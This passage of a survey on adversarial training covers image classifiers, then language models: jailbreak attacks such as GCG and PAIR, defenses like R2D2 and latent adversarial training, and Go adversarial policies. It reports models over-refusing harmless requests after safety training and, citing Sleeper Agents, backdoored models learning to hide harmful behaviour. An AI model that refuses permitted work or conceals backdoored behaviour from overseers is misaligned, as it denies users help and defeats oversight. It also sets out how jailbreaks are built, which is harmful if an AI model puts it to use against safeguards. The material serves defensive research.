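1. Early in training, the loss is nearly linear around each image. One step finds almost as bad a perturbation as many steps do, and accuracy under FGSM and PGD is similar.
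2. The attack always lands at about the same distance from the image. The network can therefore lower its training loss by becoming accurate at that distance, without becoming accurate at the distances in between.
3. The loss surface bends, and the decision boundary starts to wrap around the clean image and its attacked version.
4. A pocket of wrong answers opens between the two. FGSM jumps over the pocket, but the smaller steps of PGD land in it. Since the training attack no longer finds any errors, training rarely repairs the damage.

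The collapse often takes less than one epoch. In a network that had collapsed after training at ε = 8, FGSM perturbations of size 3 cut accuracy to 38.2%, but those of size 5 left it at 91.3%. PGD brought it below 1% at both sizes. A random start helps because it varies the perturbations the attack produces, but a step of 16 removes this benefit by pushing every pixel to the edge of the ball. The failure of Mądry's FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network under PGD is as consistent with this account as with label leaking.

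One remedy is to penalize the bending directly. GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, compares the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random point η in the ball:

cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) )

The cosine is 1 if both gradients point the same way, as they would if the loss were linear. GradAlign adds a term to the training loss that rewards a high cosine, which keeps a single step informative. But the term needs extra gradient computations. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports that GradAlign took almost three times as long as random-start FGSM on CIFAR-10 and longer than PGD training on Tiny ImageNet.

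GradAlign and most of its rivals have settings that must be tuned, and training a network several times to find a good one can use up the time saved by not using PGD. Teymourian and colleagues argued that many fast methods hide this extra computation. They tested the methods on PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue. GradAlign reached at most 8.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD at any of five settings, and ZeroGrad reached at most 16.4%. ELLE did well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10, but its best setting on one was four times its best setting on the other.

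Teymourian and colleagues' own method, SORA, compares two gradients that one-step training computes anyway and shortens the step when they diverge. With one fixed set of settings, it reached 45.6% accuracy on PathMNIST and roughly matched the best earlier one-step method on CIFAR-10. The PathMNIST comparison somewhat favors SORA, because they used that dataset to choose two of its three settings. Across the 27 combinations they tried there, its accuracy ranged from 19.9% to 46.9%.

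### Robust overfitting

PGD training can also overfit, but more slowly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks become less robust on test images if they train too long, whereas ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images or at least get no worse. They trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold after 100. Robust test error, the share of attacked test images that the network gets wrong, soon fell to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust error on the training images kept falling. Clean test error improved slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so tracking clean accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

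This robust overfitting also appeared on three other datasets, and was worst on ImageNet, where further training of a released network raised robust error from 62.7% to 85.5%. A stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting, but robust overfitting shows up only on new images, under the same attack used in training. One-step training that avoids catastrophic overfitting can still lead to robust overfitting.

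The simplest remedy is to stop training early, and it changed the ranking of methods. Zhang's group had reported 43.4% robust error for a TRADES network saved soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which seemed a large advance over PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. PGD training stopped at its best point had slightly lower error than the early TRADES network, with 42.3% against 43.4% under the attack that Zhang's group used and 43.2% against 45.0% under Rice's stronger version.

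Rice and colleagues had picked the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) by its error on the test set, which makes the result look better than a user could expect. To measure this bias, they set aside 1,000 training images for a smaller network and used them to decide when to stop training. The checkpoint chosen this way had a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the one chosen on the test set, so the bias was small.

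Neither larger weight penalties, nor masking patches of images, nor blending pairs of images clearly beat early stopping. Larger networks were more robust but also overfitted. Only additional training images gave a substantial further gain.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

In the comparison with TRADES, using a different implementation of PGD changed a network's error by up to 1.6 points, about as much as the difference between the two training methods. Other groups used different numbers of steps and restarts, and some defenses had passed only because their designers tested them with attacks that were too weak. Researchers could not rank methods by results from such different tests.

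In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, a fixed group of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that fools the network, and one is a black-box random search. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Like accuracy under PGD, this is only an upper limit on a network's accuracy against the strongest possible attack.

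Pan and Yao used AutoAttack to compare more than twenty training methods on one network, with the same number of epochs and no extra data. A one-step method called SSAT had 51.5% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 38.3% under AutoAttack. Wong's random-start FGSM averaged 43.1% across three runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, which suggests it remained prone to collapse.

Pan and Yao concluded that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but the comparison depends on whether PGD training uses weight averaging, as all the fast methods did. With weight averaging, the final network is a running average of the weights over many updates. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD training reached 44.3%, while PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.5%, the best result. LIET, a one-step method from Pan and Yao's group, reached 50.0% in 37% of the time.

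### Unlabelled and generated images

The extra images in Rice's experiment came from a 2019 method by Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues. An ordinary classifier predicts labels for unlabelled photographs, and adversarial training then uses these photographs along with the original training set. Adding 500,000 such photographs to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images lowered the smaller network's best robust error from 46.7% to 40.2%.

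Later groups replaced the photographs with synthetic images from diffusion models, which turn random noise into images over many small steps and can generate as many as training needs. In 2023 Wang, Pang and colleagues used better diffusion models to reach 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. Another group added only 0.4 points by changing the network design.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, using image generators of seven different qualities. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which combined clean and attacked performance:

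L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow, but E remains however large the network and data become. The formula was new in making B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images, so it could predict the effect of a better generator.

The fits also show how best to divide additional computation between network size and data. With one of the best generators, ten times as much computation is best used to train a network about 3.6 times as large on 2.7 times as many images. With the worst generator, the figures are about 5.4 and 1.9, because additional poor images help less. Earlier record-holding models were far from the best balance. By following it, Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 20% less training computation, then reached 74% accuracy under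 AutoAttack with more computation and 300 million synthetic images.

Their formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times more than their best network used. This prediction extrapolates very far and assumes the training method stays the same, so a better method could level off at a different accuracy.

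The ceiling may partly reflect the test itself. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that about 10% of all attacked test images no longer fit their original labels, so people would score only about 90%. On that estimate, more than a third of the network's remaining errors are on images whose labels are no longer right. This need not contradict the finding by Yang's group that CIFAR-10 images from different classes are much further apart than an attack with ε = 8 can reach. Yang's group measured distances between existing photographs, and an attacked horse may come to look like a deer that is not in the dataset, or like nothing in particular.

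Pan and Yao, citing earlier work by Pan and colleagues, warned that hundreds of millions of synthetic images may include many that closely resemble the test images, which would inflate the scores. Their own benchmark therefore bans such data.

### The records in 2026

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 adversarially trained networks in four RobustBench rankings with ordinary classifiers. The most robust network in each ranking used MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training:

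| Dataset and limit | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit of 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The newest network in these rankings dated from 2024. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, clean and robust accuracy were both well above Mądry's 87.3% and 45.8%, even though AutoAttack is a harder test than 20-step PGD. The record network was still 5.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary network.

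That gap overstates how much accuracy adversarial training loses, because the best ordinary classifiers use different designs and some had extra training data. Ordinary wide networks similar to the record holder score about 95% to 96% on CIFAR-10, which would put the gap nearer two points. But Bunzel found no published clean accuracy for an ordinary network of exactly that design, and the robust network may also have benefited from more data. On ImageNet, Bunzel could match all 30 robust networks with ordinary networks of the same design, and the robust ones were on average 8.5 points less accurate.

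## Text, language models and Go, 2016–2026

Adversarial training on images relies on small changes to pixel values. Text cannot change as gradually because a language model processes it as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. An attacker can still use gradients to help choose which tokens to replace, but then has to try out whole replacements. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt.

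It is also hard to decide which changes an attacker may make. Replacing "good" with "bad" changes one word of a film review and reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. For a chatbot, the aim is to prevent harmful answers rather than wrong labels, so any prompt that gets a harmful answer is a successful attack, or jailbreak, whether or not it resembles some original prompt. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) therefore treats robustness to small perturbations and robustness to jailbreaks as different problems. Training against small perturbations makes a model's output change smoothly with its input, while training against jailbreaks restricts what the model may output.

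### Perturbing word embeddings

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of learned numbers, and these can change by tiny amounts. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, moved the perturbation there. They joined the embeddings of a text into one long vector v and took a single step of length ε that made the correct label y less likely:

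r = −ε · g / ‖g‖₂, where g = ∇ᵥ log p(y | v)

This is FGSM with a limit on the length of the whole perturbation instead of on each value. Rescaling the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance kept the network from making the perturbation negligible by learning very large embeddings.

Miyato and colleagues proposed this only to improve ordinary accuracy. A perturbed embedding matches no word, so an attacker who can only type text cannot produce one. On IMDB film reviews, adversarial training lowered test error from 7.39% to 6.21%, while random perturbations lowered it only to 7.20%. A variant that also used unlabelled reviews reached 5.91%. Adversarial training also separated the embeddings of words with the same grammatical role but different meanings. For example, "bad" fell from third to nineteenth among the nearest neighbours of "good". Later methods such as FreeLB and SMART used embedding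 perturbations in larger pretrained models, again mainly for accuracy.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, used only real text, with people as the attackers. They built a system that continued fan-fiction stories. A generator took three sentences and produced a fourth, and a classifier rejected the new sentence if it introduced an injury to any character. The researchers treated any injury the classifier missed as a stand-in for a catastrophic failure.

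The team trained the first classifier on about 166,000 labelled excerpts, then retrained it after each of three rounds of attack:

1. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier missed.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these examples, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier also missed.
3. Contractors rewrote excerpts with a tool that used gradients to highlight the most influential words. It also listed substitutes in order of how far each lowered the injury score.

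Contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find an adversarial example against the first classifier by hand and 13 minutes with the tool. Against the last classifier, they took 44 minutes by hand and 26 with the tool. On ordinary excerpts, each classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the improvement. The team could also set a very strict threshold, at which the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts. After a rejection, the generator produced another sentence, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones.

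Still, an attacker with the tool could usually succeed within half an hour. The contractors' later examples tended to be milder, such as a sentence that only implied a death, but researchers using their own strategies still found examples that described injuries directly. Examples that fooled the last classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that retraining left old weaknesses in place and created few new ones.

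### Training against jailbreaks

For chatbots, automated attacks made it possible to return to something like the min-max problem. Let x be a harmful request, y_safe a safe answer such as a refusal, and y_harm the harmful answer that the attacker wants. (Some papers write y for the safe answer and others write it for the harmful one.) Let q be an ordinary question and a a good answer to it. Training then solves

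min over θ of E[ −log p(y_safe | x + δ*) + log p(y_harm | x + δ*) ] + E[ −log p(a | q) ]

where δ* is the allowed change that makes y_harm most likely. The first term rewards the safe answer under attack, and the second penalizes the harmful one. The third preserves the model's usefulness, because a model could satisfy the first two by refusing everything. Unlike in Mądry's problem, the attacker does not maximize the trainer's whole loss, only the probability of one harmful answer.

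The methods differ mainly in what the attacker may change. R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced with HarmBench, searches for actual text. Its attack, GCG, uses gradients to propose token replacements and keeps those that make the harmful answer more likely. One search against a model with 7 billion parameters took 20 minutes, far too long to repeat for every update. The team therefore borrowed a shortcut from free adversarial training and kept a pool of 180 attack prompts throughout training. Each update ran five more GCG steps on eight of the prompts, and every 50 updates the program reset a fifth of the pool to keep it varied. Training took 16 hours on eight GPUs.

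GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. R2D2 reduced the success of every attack tested, but it helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request. Similarly, training image classifiers on ℓ∞ perturbations had given little protection against ℓ1 perturbations.

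In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) replaced the text search with ten gradient steps on the embeddings. They capped the change to each token's embedding at 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. One update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2, partly because the batches were a quarter of the size.

Robustness to these perturbations carried over to real prompts. On 40 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against a Zephyr model trained this way and 40% against the R2D2 model. Fine-tuning a smaller model without the perturbations did not make it more robust, so the gains did not come from the refusal examples alone. But PAIR often succeeded against two of the five models.

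Xhonneux and colleagues also found that R2D2 refused many harmless requests, including "Tell me a story". Common benchmarks had missed this because their questions are not in the chat format that triggers refusals. The group's own models refused far fewer harmless requests, but they too sometimes reacted more to a request's style than to its content.

### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training perturbs a network's internal activations, the numbers one layer passes to the next. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used it in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* to defend against failures for which they had no example inputs. Activations represent more abstract concepts than the input does, so perturbing them might produce failures that a search over prompts would miss.

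Casper's attack pushed the model away from the correct output in any direction. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead pushed it towards a specific harmful answer. They perturbed four layers, with a separate limit on each, and changed only the activations at the prompt's tokens.

On Llama 3 8B, the most successful attack worked 48.8% of the time before any further training. Ordinary refusal training cut this to 13.5%, and adding both embedding and internal perturbations cut it to 6.8%. The success rate of the PAIR attack rose from 8.9% to 14.3% with refusal training alone, but fell to 3.3% with the perturbations. This training also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.9% to 61.3%.

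Sheshadri and colleagues also compared the methods on Llama 2 7B, measuring computation in passes through the network:

| Further training | Harmless requests answered | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 0 |
| Refusal training | 93.6% | 1 |
| R2D2 | 93.8% | 6,558 |
| Embedding perturbations | 94.4% | 9 |
| Embedding and internal perturbations | 96.2% | 9 |

The combined method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure of robustness and general ability. It needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours, so counting passes exaggerates how much compute it saves.

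Internal perturbations may also help with backdoors, hidden behaviors that a particular trigger in the prompt sets off. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) found that adversarial training could teach a backdoored model to conceal its harmful behavior without removing that behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five other backdoored models without using the triggers. In one of them, the safety score of responses to the trigger was −12.9 before this training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training, and 2.7 after preference training with internal perturbations. They suggested that the method could solve the *Sleeper Agents* problem, but they did not test it on those models. Their training also used examples of the general kind of harm to remove.

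They also tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge. Retraining on two examples recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance in models that had unlearned the knowledge through standard methods, and 59.9% in those that had unlearned it with latent adversarial training. Much of the knowledge was therefore still in the network, or at least easy to restore.

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) found similar strengths and weaknesses when they compared latent adversarial training with their own defense, which adjusts selected internal features while the model is running, without retraining it. Latent adversarial training reached higher peak safety on three of four models, though with about twice as much training data. On the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, their defense was about as safe and preserved much more of the model's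 usefulness. Their defense also lets users adjust the balance between safety and usefulness after training.

### A theory of embedding perturbations

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, asked why training on embeddings that no one can type should protect against real prompts. They studied a much simpler model, a linear transformer that reads N worked examples of a linear function and predicts its value at a new point. Training perturbs the embedding of each example by up to ε. The attacker then changes the last M examples themselves by up to ρ, much as a jailbreak might add text to the end of a prompt. They proved that

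error under attack ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The O notation omits constant factors. The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε increases the denominator and so lowers the upper limit on the error, but the error itself may not fall, and part of the limit does not depend on ε. The singular values also come from the trained model and may change with ε. The result makes the transfer from embeddings to inputs plausible, but it does not prove that it happens in a chatbot, which has to recognize harmful requests.

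The formula favors embedding matrices whose singular values are neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang therefore modified Xhonneux's method to penalize the spread of these values. The table compares the two versions. The win rate, a measure of usefulness, is the share of answers that a judge preferred to an older model's.

| Model | GCG success, original | Standard | With penalty | Win rate, original | Standard | With penalty |
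|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

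Both versions made GCG much less successful, but they could also make the models far less useful, especially Mistral. The penalty helped Vicuna keep most of its usefulness, but on Llama 3.1 it lowered the win rate by 16 points and improved protection against GCG by only one point. It is unclear how much of the difference between the versions comes from the penalty, because the version with the penalty also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, and changing the penalty's strength had no consistent effect.

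### Training without a target answer

Latent methods that target a fixed harmful answer train the model against only a narrow range of failures. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) removed the target. Its attack learns many directions at once. It adds each one to the activations at an early layer and measures the average change at a later layer across a batch of harmful requests. These changes form the columns of a matrix C, and the attack maximizes the nuclear norm of C, the sum of its singular values.

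This measure rewards changes that are large and different from each other. Two changes of length 1 in the same direction give a nuclear norm of about 1.41, while two at right angles give 2. The model normally refuses harmful requests, so a large, consistent change in its later activations often means it has stopped refusing. Different directions led to different kinds of harmful response, such as role-play or computer code. The outer step trains the model to refuse under all these perturbations and to keep its original answers to harmless questions.

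Chen and colleagues compared the method with four earlier latent methods, including Sheshadri's. The attack columns below give average harmfulness scores out of 100, where lower is safer. The coding attack disguises requests as programming tasks. The last column gives the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Model and training | GCG | Coding attack | Over-refusal |
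|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 49.9 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| Sheshadri's method | 6.9 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
| Target-free | 1.3 | 6.3 | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 29.8 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
| Sheshadri's method | 4.5 | 19.2 | 38.4% |
| Target-free | 2.2 | 8.3 | 19.5% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 63.3 | 25.9 | 1.2% |
| Sheshadri's method | 9.7 | 22.8 | 4.7% |
| Target-free | 3.2 | 8.9 | 4.2% |

The advantage is clearest against the coding attack, whose score barely fell under any of the four earlier methods. Over-refusal still roughly doubled on Qwen and Llama and more than tripled on Mistral, where three of the earlier methods refused less. These rates may be lower than they would be elsewhere, because the team also trained on other requests from the same over-refusal benchmark.

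In a further test, training on the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training on all 512, and better than training on one targeted direction. Chen and colleagues concluded that variety matters more than number, though a comparison with 64 similar directions would strengthen the evidence. They also acknowledged that adding vectors to activations explores only a limited region around the model's normal states.

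These comparisons mostly used existing attacks, not ones designed to defeat the particular defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 defenses against jailbreaks and related attacks. Their success rates exceeded 90% against most of the defenses, although the original evaluations of most had found rates near zero. Some of the defenses relied on fine-tuning models on fixed sets of attacks, so low success rates for familiar attacks are weak evidence of robustness to new ones.

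### Image encoders and Go programs

CLIP is a model that matches images with text. In *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022), Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced TeCoA, which fine-tunes CLIP to match attacked images with the correct class descriptions. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues instead trained CLIP's image encoder to give attacked images nearly the same embeddings as the originals, so that chatbots already using CLIP could adopt the robust encoder without retraining.

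The rules of Go define both the allowed moves and the winner, so researchers don't have to define a perturbation set or a harmful answer. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a program stronger than any human player. Its most effective strategy led KataGo to build a ring of stones that the program wrongly judged safe. KataGo's developers then added positions from such attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained a new adversary that beat the updated program in 91% of games. They also alternately retrained KataGo and its adversary for nine rounds, but the final adversary still won 81% of the time. A program they trained from scratch with a different network design lost 78% of its games to another new adversary.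 Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring strategy.
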